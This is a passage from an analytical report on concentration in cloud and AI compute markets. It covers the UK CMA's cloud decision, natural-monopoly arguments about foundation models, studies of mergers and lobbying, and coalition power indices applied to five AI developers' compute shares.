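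PaaS is different because smaller providers had 30–40% of revenue in 2023. If the shares add up to 100%, the five providers that the CMA lists separately (the big three, Oracle and IBM) contribute 950 to 1,900 points to the index. The rest depends on how a few hundred smaller sellers divide the remaining revenue. PaaS is therefore probably concentrated but not highly concentrated by the CMA's thresholds. The final decision uses those same descriptions for the two markets.

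The total revenue of each market was also uncertain. The CMA had direct figures from 11 providers and filled in the rest with data from two research firms, IDC and Synergy. Together, IDC and Synergy listed about 70 companies in IaaS and 281 in PaaS. The CMA removed IaaS companies that did not fit its definition, but thought it impractical to check every PaaS company in the same way.

Because of problems like these, the CMA used shares of supply as its main indicator of concentration. This avoids squaring the share of the "Other" category, but the shares still depend on the same estimates of total revenue.

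### Objections to the concentration figures

Amazon submitted its own HHI figures and said they showed that concentration had fallen between 2019 and 2023. The CMA replied that the fall happened only in 2023, after years of overall stability, and should not count as a trend. It also noted that the market was probably concentrated even on Amazon's figures.

Amazon also objected to the CMA's market definition. It argued that the CMA should have counted companies that run their own servers, as well as finished software that customers use over the internet. Including them would lower Amazon's share. The CMA kept its narrower definition. Two academics also told the CMA that the market was competitive. One used figures from the data company Statista for Europe as a whole, but the CMA considered its own data more reliable.

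The International Center for Law and Economics' *Response to provisional decision* objects that market shares and HHIs are only a starting point, as Shapiro and others had already argued about concentration in general. The CMA's decision did not rely on shares alone, so the objection is not a serious problem for it.

### Profits, switching and Microsoft's software

The CMA found that Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital in cloud services for several years. High shares are more worrying because new competitors would struggle to enter and compete those profits away. A new IaaS provider has to spend heavily on data centers and servers, and would find it hard to recover much of that money if it failed. Larger providers also have lower average costs.

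Fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year, so today's market shares partly reflect choices customers made long ago. For this reason, the CMA also looked at revenue growth and new customers. Google accounted for 10–20% of the growth in IaaS revenue in 2023, compared with 5–10% of total IaaS revenue.

For its measure based on new customers, the CMA counted a customer as new in the first year it spent more than $100. A company that spent $200 on a trial and $10 million in a later year would count as an existing customer that year, even though nearly all of that spending was new. When the CMA tested higher thresholds for the three largest providers, Microsoft had the most new customers at $500 and $1,000, but Amazon had the most at $10,000.

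Customers rarely switch clouds, partly because cloud companies charge egress fees when they move data out. Cloud services also differ from one another, so customers who switch may have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Large customers often use more than one cloud but still spend most of their cloud budget with one provider.

Microsoft has a further advantage because many companies depend on its software, including Windows Server and the SQL Server database. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for this software than it charged some customers of its own cloud. Amazon and Google passed on at least part of that cost. An HHI could not reveal this practice, because the practice depends on how a software market and a cloud market are related. The practice also harms Google, whose small share adds at most 100 points to the IaaS index.

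The CMA concluded that three things harmed competition: concentration combined with barriers to entry, obstacles to switching, and Microsoft's licensing. It calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, a figure chosen only as an illustration, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year of the £10.5 billion they spend.

It also found no current harm from the free credits that large clouds give to customers, or from discounts for committing to spend a certain amount, because rivals could compete profitably against those discounts. That conclusion covers such agreements only in their current form, and it may not apply to a contract as large as Anthropic's with Amazon.

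### Whether the findings cover AI compute

The shares in this case cover little AI compute. The CMA's *Summary of provisional decision* treats ordinary processors and AI chips as separate IaaS markets. The revenue data included some rental of AI chips because providers could not always separate it, but the CMA understood the amounts were small.

In its final decision, the CMA said that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services. Customers could not use rented AI chips in place of ordinary cloud computing, and the few who rented them were mainly AI developers. The CMA considered Microsoft, Amazon and Google strong in AI computing and other providers significantly weaker, but it did not find that any of the three had market power in that area.

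The leading companies may also rank differently in AI compute. Google had 5–10% of IaaS in 2024, but at the end of 2025 it owned a quarter of the world's AI chips. Even if only half of those chips served its cloud, it would have had about as much rentable AI compute as Amazon. Smaller suppliers also matter more, since Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX have all rented out large fleets. An authority that applied the UK's cloud shares to AI compute would overstate Amazon's position relative to Google's and could miss SpaceX.

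Barriers to switching clouds probably affect some customers more than others. Anthropic can move work between clouds more easily than most customers because it uses a mix of chips. A business that buys access to AI models through its existing cloud still faces the same egress fees and technical obstacles. The CMA expected AI to become more important in how customers choose a cloud. If it does, customers' existing cloud could start to determine which AI models they use.

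### What followed the UK decision

The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the board consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services. A 2024 law created this status, which lets the CMA set conduct rules for individual companies. The group thought this was the only remedy that could deal with all three problems.

The board did not follow the recommendation. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies offered to remove egress fees for customers who switch and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also promised products that would connect their data centers directly to each other and to Google's. The board decided to review progress after six months. It had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead.

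Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls the decision a surprise and suggests the CMA may be underusing its new powers. The board kept the option of formal action, but the commitments are voluntary, and the CMA said it remained to be seen how well they would work.

The CMA opened the software investigation in May 2026 and in October proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status for its business software. It cited barriers to switching, according to Ingham's *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026). The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). It is also examining bundling and the position of companies that compete with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so the case may affect which AI assistants British office workers can use, though it does not concern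 AI chips or model training.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act, although neither met the Act's numerical thresholds. Gatekeepers have to follow a fixed list of rules, and a third investigation asked whether those rules suit cloud services. The Commission aimed to finish the two company investigations in about a year.

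### Whether foundation models are a natural monopoly

A competition authority assessing AI models has to decide whether having a small number of developers is temporary or normal for the industry. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two could.

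Their main reason is that training a model costs a great deal but running it costs little. If training costs F, each use costs c and customers use the model q times, then

Average cost = F ÷ q + c

The average falls as q grows, so the developer with the most customers can charge the least. Two developers with similar models would each have to pay F. Vipra and Korinek add that one company can make several related models more cheaply than several companies could, that early leaders have an advantage, and that computing power, data and skilled staff are scarce. They reject a Google engineer's claim, in a leaked 2023 memo, that the industry had no significant barriers to entry. But they expect intense competition among models behind the frontier.

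Their assumption that running models is cheap now looks too strong, because OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference. If a developer uses half its compute for research and training and half for serving customers, doubling its customers would raise its total compute by 50% and lower its compute per customer by 25%. If inference used no compute, the drop per customer would be 50%. Scale is still an advantage, but a smaller one than for a product that costs almost nothing to supply.

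The evidence since 2023 also points away from a single winner. That year, Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear leader, with Google DeepMind and Anthropic as its main rivals. Since then, xAI has made the largest known training run, and by the end of 2025 compute among the five leading American developers was as concentrated as if 4.5 developers had equal shares. Du's index for inference sales, though uncertain, more than halved over three years. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have entered successfully behind the frontier, which is consistent with the prediction of intense competition.

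But entry at the frontier has been very expensive. xAI needed a data center the size of Colossus 1, and Meta and Google could pay for their models from their other businesses. Inflection, which Vipra and Korinek listed among the leading laboratories, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Vipra and Korinek also allowed for "a small number of" leading producers, so a market with five large developers is consistent with their view, though so far it counts against the stronger claim of natural monopoly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), a later version of their paper, describes fierce competition among the leaders and treats greater concentration as a future possibility.

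They recommend that authorities keep the market open to new developers, and in particular stop leading developers from extending their power into the products built on their models. They also suggest that the most advanced models may need to be regulated like public utilities. They see safety arguments both for and against concentration. A developer with few competitors has less reason to rush out a risky model, but a fault in one dominant model could affect the whole economy.

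### What authorities have said about models and their inputs

Official reports on foundation models mostly share this concern about inputs and about companies that operate at several levels of the supply chain. They rely much more on descriptions of contracts and barriers than on an HHI.

The CMA published its first report on foundation models in September 2023 and an update in April 2024. The first report set out principles for keeping the market open, such as continuing access to inputs and a choice of models for businesses. The CMA was more worried in the update, which described more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The number of links shows how connected the companies are, but not how much control any link gives.

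In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority identified computing power, data, skilled staff and money as the main barriers to entry. It was concerned about developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and recommended closer scrutiny of minority stakes. In a June 2025 report, Japan's Fair Trade Commission also considered restricted access to inputs, as well as partnerships that companies use to obtain skilled staff. India's authority focused more on firms that use AI. It discussed the risk that pricing algorithms could help companies collude in an October 2025 study, and encouraged firms to audit their own systems.

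The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the best access to contracts. Its January 2025 staff report used documents it had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide. Through their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue or profit and some rights to be consulted, and the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The report warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, reduce other developers' access to computing and staff, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. It did not say that any of the deals was illegal.

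The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a background paper for a meeting of competition authorities, looks at the physical supply chain instead. It finds high concentration and high barriers to entry, often with only a few suppliers at each level. Companies are also buying stakes in one another and expanding into neighbouring levels. The OECD worries that a powerful supplier could bundle its products to shut out rivals. It also sees a risk that a few sellers may find it easier to collude as parts of the supply chain mature and products become standardised, which is the danger Stigler's theory describes.

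The paper reports that authorities in OECD countries had so far taken little enforcement action, although some investigations were under way. It suggests that authorities hire technical experts, make merger rules flexible enough to cover purchases of young competitors, and argue for public computing resources to help smaller developers. Those resources would reduce dependence on the large cloud providers without requiring a finding that the providers had broken the law.

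### Why the partnership reviews ended early

The CMA also reviewed the largest partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers under merger law. In each case it first had to decide whether the deal counted as a merger it could review. A deal qualifies in the UK if one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, even without a majority stake, and the deal meets a test based on turnover or share of supply.

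| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover was too low, and the companies did not meet the share-of-supply test |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved up to control |

The CMA never reached the question of whether these partnerships were good or bad for competition. Its decision on Google is consistent with treating Google's stake in Anthropic as silent. Its decision on Microsoft is odder, since the CMA accepted that Microsoft could influence OpenAI. A further increase in that influence would have counted as a new merger only if it had reached a higher legal level of control. A company can therefore become much more important to a developer, for example by supplying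 most of its compute, without triggering a review.

In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology amounted to a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot was a weak competitor with few UK users. The CMA could therefore review the transfer of a whole team between companies, but not the much larger partnerships that left the developers formally independent.

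## Why merger thresholds do not register political control

The competition authorities asked who could raise prices, lock in customers or shut out rivals. Political control is a different matter: it is the ability of a company, government or coalition to settle public matters, or to escape the checks on it, against the resistance of others. An official line at an HHI of 1,800 can look like a warning level for power in general, but there are five reasons not to read it that way:

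1. The agencies set the thresholds to predict harm to competition.
2. The thresholds apply only when companies make a deal.
3. The index contains no information about who the holders are or who can give them orders.
4. It contains no information about how large they are in absolute terms.
5. Political control can change suddenly at a decisive point, while the index changes gradually.

Each of these is open to a serious objection.

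### Thresholds set for prices

The economic case for using the HHI is based on profit margins and collusion. It doesn't cover the point at which companies start to win disputes with governments.

One objection is that merger law has political roots. In the Philadelphia case behind the 30% presumption, the two banks argued that merging would let them compete with the big New York banks for large national loans. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that benefit, because any company could use the same argument to justify merging until it was as large as its industry's leader. Pitofsky (1979), in *The Political Content of Antitrust*, considers this policy of containment central to what Congress wanted, and Congress wanted it partly for political reasons.

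But the political origin of these thresholds doesn't mean they measure political control. Neither the 30% nor the 1,800 threshold comes from a study of companies that overpowered a government, so there is no particular reason to expect political control to begin at either level.

### Rules that wait for a deal

Google gained share in 2025 without any deal for the agencies to review. Anyone can calculate the index without a merger, as the CMA did for cloud services. But the American threshold applies only to mergers, so a market can stay at 5,000 for years without triggering the presumption.

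Some deals change political power without raising the HHI. Pitofsky imagined a wealthy family buying the leading newspaper in each of the twenty largest American cities. A newspaper in Boston hardly competes for readers with one in Chicago, so the HHI in each city would stay the same, while the family would gain much influence over national politics. The index would rise if an analyst defined a single national market for newspapers, but the analyst would be choosing that market because of the political worry, since readers don't treat the two papers as substitutes.

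### Who can give the orders

Suppose ten companies each own 10% of a country's AI compute. The HHI is 10 × 10², or 1,000. Now suppose the law lets the government order any of them to run or refuse any job, and all ten obey. One actor controls all the compute, but the HHI is still 1,000.

If two of the ten merged, the index would rise to 1,200. Neither American presumption would apply, and the merger would meet the European conditions for being probably harmless. Political control would not change, because both companies already took the same orders. If parliament repealed the law instead, political control would change completely, but the index would stay the same.

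In a second country, two companies own 50% each, so the HHI is 5,000. Any large public project needs the consent of both, and they disagree about everything. Each can block the other, but neither can settle a public matter by itself. Customers still have good reason to worry about prices with only two sellers.

If one government commands all ten companies, as in the first case, an analyst can count them as one holder, and the HHI becomes 10,000. Grouping the world's AI chips by country works in a similar way. But the analyst must first find out who obeys whom, which already answers the political question, and calculating the HHI adds nothing to that answer.

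Grouping companies is also difficult when a government can give them some orders and not others. *Artificial Intelligence* describes work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states with authority over the central points of economic networks can cut off adversaries or collect information that passes through. A government might have the first power over ten cloud companies but not the second. The companies would then count as one holder when measuring control over access, and as ten when measuring control over information.

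Two companies that disagree on everything else may both want lower taxes on data centers, and they would act together on that issue. If new AI rules needed both companies' consent, either could block them, and both would escape a check on their power. An HHI of 5,000, the value for two companies with equal shares, is therefore compatible with deadlock, joint control, or two companies that nobody can regulate.

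Concentration might still matter if a government finds a few large companies easier to command than many small ones. Ducci and Miller argue that politicians can capture large firms, and that antitrust regulators who try to fight this may make it worse. But they distinguish a firm's size from its market power, and the HHI does not measure size.

### Shares and absolute size

Political control depends on how powerful a company is relative to the government and the public as well as its rivals, but market shares compare it only with its rivals.

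Marciniak (2026) observes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a few very large data center customers can affect what an electricity system builds, while remaining free to choose another jurisdiction. In parts of London where data centers compete for grid connections, limited capacity has delayed new housing. If all the data center companies doubled their demand, they would put more pressure on the grid, but their shares would stay the same.

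Absolute size is also an incomplete measure of political control, because a large company that a regulator can inspect, fine and replace may have less control than a small one with a monopoly on something essential.

### Decisive points

In the earlier example of a country with ten equal companies, the government might be able to command only some of them. In this example, it wants to run a surveillance system that needs 60% of the country's compute, and the other companies refuse to help. The table counts the companies that obey as one holder.

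| Companies that obey | HHI | Can the government run the system? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,600 | No |
| 4 | 2,200 | No |
| 5 | 3,000 | No |
| 6 | 4,000 | Yes |
| 7 | 5,200 | Yes |

The index passes 1,800 when the fourth company gives in, although the government still can't run the system. The government can run it once the sixth company gives in, but that adds 1,000 points to the index, only slightly more than the 800 that the fifth added.

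A change in control can be even harder to see in the HHI when there are only two companies. If decisions require a simple majority of compute, two companies with 50% each are deadlocked at an HHI of 5,000. If one of them reaches 51%, it wins every vote, but the HHI rises only to 5,002. Coalition power indices start from the points where a shift in shares changes who can win a vote.

Much political influence is more gradual. A company that doubles its lobbying budget may get somewhat more attention from lawmakers, but it doesn't suddenly control them. A measure that rises smoothly suits this kind of influence well enough. The fifth reason therefore applies only where there is a vote, a veto or a minimum amount of compute that a project needs. No fixed level of the HHI marks the decisive point in those cases, because it depends on the voting or veto rules and on how much compute the project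 needs.

Marciniak describes how companies can govern parts of social life privately, through their terms of service and technical standards. This threatens people's rights most when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque and there is no effective way to challenge them. Market shares give some evidence about how hard a provider is to replace, but almost none about the other three conditions.

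### The political aims of American antitrust

Antitrust was not always a purely economic subject. In 1950 Congress strengthened the merger provisions of the Clayton Act with an amendment sponsored by Representative Emanuel Celler and Senator Estes Kefauver. Celler read to Congress from a report which claimed that monopolies in steel, rubber and coal had brought Hitler to power. The report also warned that concentrated industry made it easier for a "war-minded government" to mobilise. Celler was therefore worried both about companies capturing a state and about a state taking command of companies, as in the example of the ten equal firms.

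Kefauver argued that people who lose control of their economic welfare also lose the means to direct their political future. He expected that the public would eventually take over a highly concentrated economy through the state, leading to fascism or socialism. According to Pitofsky, almost every supporter of the bill who spoke expressed similar fears. The text Congress passed was much narrower. It prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, and does not mention democracy.

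The Supreme Court then applied the law very strictly. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), it objected to a combined share of only 5%, because approving that merger would have required courts to approve similar ones until a few companies dominated the industry. In *Von's Grocery* (1966), it blocked a merger of two Los Angeles food retailers with a combined share of 7.5%. By the 2ab formula, the first merger could have added at most 12.5 points to the HHI and the second at most 28, far below the 100 points that today's American presumptions require. Pitofsky thinks these decisions make sense only as an attempt to stop a trend that Congress considered politically dangerous.

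He did not defend all of them. In *Von's Grocery*, the Court mistook the decline of small shops for the rise of a few powerful ones. It cited the fall in the number of single-store grocers in Los Angeles from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961. But over the same period the number of chains rose from 96 to 150, and the two largest chains' combined share fell from 21% to 14%. The grocers who might have fixed prices together, or dominated the city, were becoming less concentrated.

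### Whether a court could apply a political standard

Pitofsky wanted political concerns to have a limited role, secondary to economic ones. He named three: that concentrated economic power would create antidemocratic pressure, that a few private decision-makers would control everyone else's welfare, and that the state would have to intervene more if a few very large firms dominated the economy. These concerns would mainly affect how strict the general rules were, so judges would not have to decide whether a particular merger endangered democracy.

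Hovenkamp (2026), in *Economics or Populism?*, considers such aims too vague to guide anyone. The goal of protecting democracy, he argues, is a "blank check" because it could justify breaking up any number of companies. He would rather regulate lobbying and campaign money directly than shrink companies that became large by offering good products. He adds that the US Supreme Court might strike down antitrust rules meant to reduce companies' political influence, just as it has struck down limits on their political spending.

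Pitofsky answered the charge of vagueness by arguing that economic analysis is less exact than its supporters claim. If the sixth and eighth largest of ten companies merge, the market loses a competitor, but the merged company may challenge the leaders more effectively. Economists cannot reliably tell which effect is larger. *The Twilight of the Technocrats’ Monopoly on Antitrust?*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, goes further and argues that antitrust is unavoidably political, so the question is who decides its political content. Katz (2020), in *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law*, also thinks that courts could apply political considerations predictably.

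Hovenkamp is persuasive about individual cases, because a judge has no good way to estimate how much one merger would weaken democracy. His objection is weaker against a general rule, because legislators often set simple limits for reasons that nobody can measure exactly. But a stricter rule would still not detect political control. Even if the agencies lowered their threshold from 1,800 to 1,200, they would not flag the ten companies that obey one government.

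### Why market power might bring political power

A measure designed for one purpose can still correlate with something else. Among children, for example, shoe size rises with reading ability because both increase with age. The HHI could similarly be a useful warning of political control if concentrated industries usually gained more political influence.

There are theoretical reasons to expect this. Zingales argues that market power and political influence reinforce each other, and Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya modeled a similar loop over time. In their model, the policymaker manages competition to protect the leading company, which reduces both competition and innovation.

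Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, show with a simpler model why a merger might increase lobbying. Two companies each have a cost of 1 per unit, and the market price is

P = A + R − Q

where Q is their total output, A represents the size of the market and R is the help they get from regulation, such as a barrier against foreign competitors. Helping them costs the regulator w × R² ÷ 2, where w shows how much the regulator dislikes departing from the best policy for society. The companies' lobbying has to make up for this cost. The regulator ends up choosing the R that maximises the companies' total profit minus the cost.

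If the two companies compete, their total profit is 2(A + R − 1)² ÷ 9. If they merge, it is (A + R − 1)² ÷ 4. With A at 10 and w at 2, the results are:

| | Two competitors | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Help from regulation (R) | 2.6 | 3 |
| Total lobbying | 6.6 | 9 |

Lobbying rises by 36% because the merged company keeps more of what it gains from lobbying. The two competitors lose part of that gain by competing with each other on price.

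Absolute size also matters in the same model. Lobbying is proportional to (A − 1)², so if A rose from 10 to 19, the two competitors would lobby four times as much, but the HHI would still be 5,000.

The prediction depends on both companies wanting the same regulation. If the leader wants a rule that its challenger opposes, they lobby against each other, and Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that a merger would then reduce lobbying. This resembles the case of the two companies that block each other. Their merger would end an expensive political fight and leave the new company without an opponent, so political control could rise while lobbying fell.

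### What happened to lobbying after mergers

Cowgill and colleagues tested their theory on American companies that file public accounts, using data from 1999 to 2017. If two companies merged during that period, the researchers also added their lobbying together for the years before the merger, so a later rise could not come simply from combining two budgets. They grouped more than 15,000 companies into about 12,000 units and recorded each unit's political spending for each six-month period.

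They first compared spending before and after each merger, controlling for revenue and industry trends. In a second method, they used merger waves in the industries where each unit earned its revenue to predict how many mergers it would make, then estimated how lobbying changed with the predicted number. The table gives the average effect of one merger, with ranges for results with and without extra controls. A political action committee (PAC) is a fund that a company uses for campaign contributions.

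| Outcome | Before-and-after method | Merger-wave method |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying, per half-year | $69,000–74,000 more | $142,000–179,000 more |
| PAC contributions, per half-year | $3,900–4,500 more | $9,400–11,100 more |
| Chance of having started in-house lobbying | 1.5 points higher | 6.7–7.3 points higher |
| Chance of having started a PAC | 1.6–1.7 points higher | 4.5–4.6 points higher |

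Overall, lobbying rose by about 15% to 35% of what merging companies normally spent. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval around the $74,000 figure runs from about $8,000 to $140,000. The results for campaign contributions are weaker still. The averages also cover many companies that never lobby and a few that spend tens of millions of dollars a year, so they are a poor forecast for a merger between, say, Microsoft and Meta.

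The main worry is that something else caused both the mergers and the lobbying. Cheap imports, for instance, might push companies to merge and to lobby for protection. Cowgill and colleagues got similar results when they controlled for everything that affected a whole industry in a given half-year. They also found little sign that companies had increased their lobbying before a merger to get it approved. These findings make it fairly likely that mergers do increase lobbying, although such controls cannot rule out every cause specific to one company.

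Lobbying rose more when the merging companies were large or belonged to the same industry. Such mergers also tend to add more points to the HHI, so the rise in the index is probably a rough guide to the rise in lobbying. But the study did not test whether lobbying increases at 100 points or at an HHI of 1,800. In the 2010s the American agencies asked for further information about fewer than 4% of the mergers reported to them each year, so most of the extra lobbying probably followed mergers they had allowed without asking for it.

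### Concentrated industries do not lobby more

Comparing industries gives a different result. Hovenkamp describes a 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, which found no statistically significant link between an industry's concentration and its total lobbying as a share of revenue. Lobbying in more concentrated industries was also no more concentrated among a few organisations. The largest lobbyists stayed much the same even as the concentration of their markets changed.

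Four of the five largest American lobbyists between 1999 and 2017 were trade associations. The National Association of Realtors came second, although real estate brokerage is very fragmented. This is partly because American law lets competitors lobby together, even though they may not agree on prices, since the courts protect the right to petition the government. Hovenkamp uses this to argue that breaking up large companies would do little to reduce their political influence. A low HHI also does not imply weak political influence, because many small companies can legally act together in politics.

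Pitofsky doubted that many small companies could organise as effectively as a few large ones. Cartels with many members usually collapse, and he expected political alliances to have the same problem. The realtors are a clear counterexample, though their interests may overlap unusually closely. Cowgill and colleagues found that trade associations spent $154,000 to $209,000 more on lobbying per half-year for each merger in their industry, so concentration may make collective lobbying easier too.

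Both studies can be right, because a company may lobby more after a merger while differences in lobbying between industries depend mostly on how much each has to gain from the government. Telecommunications and pharmaceutical companies lobby heavily because regulation affects much of their business. A change in the HHI caused by a merger is therefore some evidence that political activity will increase, but the level of the HHI is weak evidence about which of two industries has more influence.

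Both studies measure political effort, which is only a step towards political control. A company may spend heavily and lose, or it may spend little and get what it wants because a government depends on its computers. A VoxEU column on the merger study suggests adding lobbying power to merger guidelines. Authorities would then need a separate political test, because the existing HHI thresholds do not provide one.

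### Whether AI companies' political spending follows their compute

Both sets of lobbying data end in 2017, before the current competition for AI compute, so they do not show whether AI companies' political spending in 2025 and 2026 followed their compute shares. The older record does not suggest a close link between a technology company's size and its lobbying. No large technology company was among the top twenty lobbyists for 1999 to 2017 as a whole, although Google was among the leaders in four of those years.

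Testing the link with newer data requires choosing between shares of compute owned and shares of compute used. For example, if OpenAI's political spending were high, spending would seem to follow use rather than ownership, because OpenAI rents nearly all its chips. Nvidia would be hard to place in either ranking. It designs most of the world's AI chips and has a great deal at stake in export controls, but its customers own and use most of those chips.

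Lobbying spending is also hard to attribute to AI or to particular companies. Google and Meta lobby about advertising, privacy and many other subjects, so their totals are a poor measure of their lobbying on AI. Money that companies give to a trade association appears in the American records as the association's own lobbying, and researchers cannot trace it to individual members.

Five developers are also too few for a convincing test. There are 120 ways to rank them, so the rankings by compute and by political spending would match exactly by chance once in 120 times. An exact match would be suggestive, but a single pair out of order would make the evidence much weaker. Following each company over several years would be more informative, because a researcher could see whether its political spending rose after its share of compute did.

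## Coalition power indices applied to AI compute

In 1964 the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, had six members, who cast 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest members could pass one, since even 31 and 28 make 59. One of them could not pass a motion with only the three smaller members, because 31 votes plus all of theirs make 56. None of the three smaller members could therefore change a result, so the member with 21 votes had no more power than the members with 2.

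In his 1965 article "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", the lawyer John Banzhaf defined the index now named after him and used it to show that the Nassau County Board of Supervisors' voting system was unfair, according to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*. A New York court adopted his standard in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967). By 1972, a Nassau County law measured a supervisor's power by the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote, according to a federal appeals court's opinion in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*.

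A holder of AI compute could be in the same position as the member with 21 votes. If several holders must combine to achieve something, each one's power depends on which combinations are large enough, and its share of compute may be a poor measure of that power.

### Swings and the two main indices

Game theorists call the Nassau board a weighted voting game. Each member's weight is its number of votes. A coalition is a group of members who support a motion, and it wins if its combined weight reaches the quota. A member has a swing when it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining.

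The Banzhaf index counts swings. In a game with n members,

Banzhaf power = the member's swings ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

The divisor is the number of coalitions that the other members could form. If each of them tossed a coin to decide its vote, the formula would give the probability that this member's vote settles the result. Researchers often divide a member's swings by everybody's swings instead, so that the figures add up to 100%. This is the normalised index. (*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) divides by 2ⁿ, which halves the first figure and leaves the normalised one alone.)

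Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had published a different index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Members join a coalition one at a time in random order, and the member who brings it up to the quota is pivotal. The index is the fraction of all possible orders in which a member is pivotal. If t members have joined before the swing, that swing contributes

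t! × (n − t − 1)! ÷ n!

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Adding up these contributions gives the member's index.

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace Banzhaf's idea to Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 was working out how many votes each country should have in a world assembly. Penrose defined a voter's power as the amount by which its chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, which is exactly half the Banzhaf figure. Banzhaf did not know of Penrose's work, and later writers overlooked it until the late 1990s.

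Felsenthal and Machover also argue that the Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over whether a motion passes, while the Shapley-Shubik index measures the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Influence is closer to political control. If a group of companies blocks a regulation, for example, the result affects everyone, and the group has no fixed prize to divide.

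### Five developers and a majority quota

Nobody appears to have published a coalition power index for AI compute, so the power figures for AI companies below illustrate the method. The closest published work is *Artificial Intelligence*, which gives an HHI for each layer of the supply chain.

By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI had 28.4% of the five leading American developers' combined compute, Google DeepMind 25.8%, Anthropic 19.4%, Meta 16.3% and SpaceXAI 10.0%. If a coalition needs more than half of this total to win, 16 of the 32 possible coalitions win.

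| Winning coalitions | Number | Who has a swing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 1 | Both |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and one other | 3 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| OpenAI or DeepMind, with two of the others | 6 | All three members |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and two others | 3 | Nobody |
| OpenAI or DeepMind, with all three others | 2 | OpenAI or DeepMind |
| All five | 1 | Nobody |

OpenAI and DeepMind are the only winning pair, with a combined 54.2%. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together have 45.7%, so they cannot win without OpenAI or DeepMind. OpenAI and DeepMind have eight swings each and the other three have four each, for a total of 28.

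For the Shapley-Shubik index, OpenAI has one swing after one other member has joined, six after two have joined and one after three. With five members, a swing counts for 6/120 after one member, 4/120 after two and 6/120 after three, so OpenAI's index is 36/120, or 30%. Anthropic's four swings all come after two members have joined, so its index is 16/120.

| Developer | Share of compute | Banzhaf power | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
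|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 50% | 2/7 (28.6%) | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 50% | 2/7 (28.6%) | 30% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 25% | 1/7 (14.3%) | 13.3% |
| Meta | 16.3% | 25% | 1/7 (14.3%) | 13.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 25% | 1/7 (14.3%) | 13.3% |

SpaceXAI has about half as much compute as Anthropic but the same power, because replacing one with the other in a coalition never changes whether the coalition wins. By Penrose's definition, OpenAI would be on the winning side 75% of the time and SpaceXAI 62.5%.

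A variant that *Power and Control in Complex Networks* calls J-power divides one point equally among the members with swings in each coalition that has at least one swing. It gives the top two 33.3% each and the others 11.1% each. Felsenthal and Machover think this method lacks a coherent justification, because it treats influence as a prize to be shared.

### How small errors change the result

Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain enough to change which coalitions win. In the table below, the power figures are normalised Banzhaf values, and every compute estimate not mentioned stays at its median.

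| Case | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, quota above half | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 2,219 |
| OpenAI has 1.4 million H100e and DeepMind 1.3 million | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2,127 |
| DeepMind has 1.2 million | 38% | 23% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 2,202 |
| Anthropic has Colossus 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 2,360 |
| Medians, quota of two thirds | 27% | 27% | 18% | 18% | 9% | 2,219 |

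In the second row, OpenAI and DeepMind together hold just under half of the total. Any three developers can win but no two can, so all five have equal power. Both figures are well inside Epoch AI's 90% intervals, so the data can't rule out this case.

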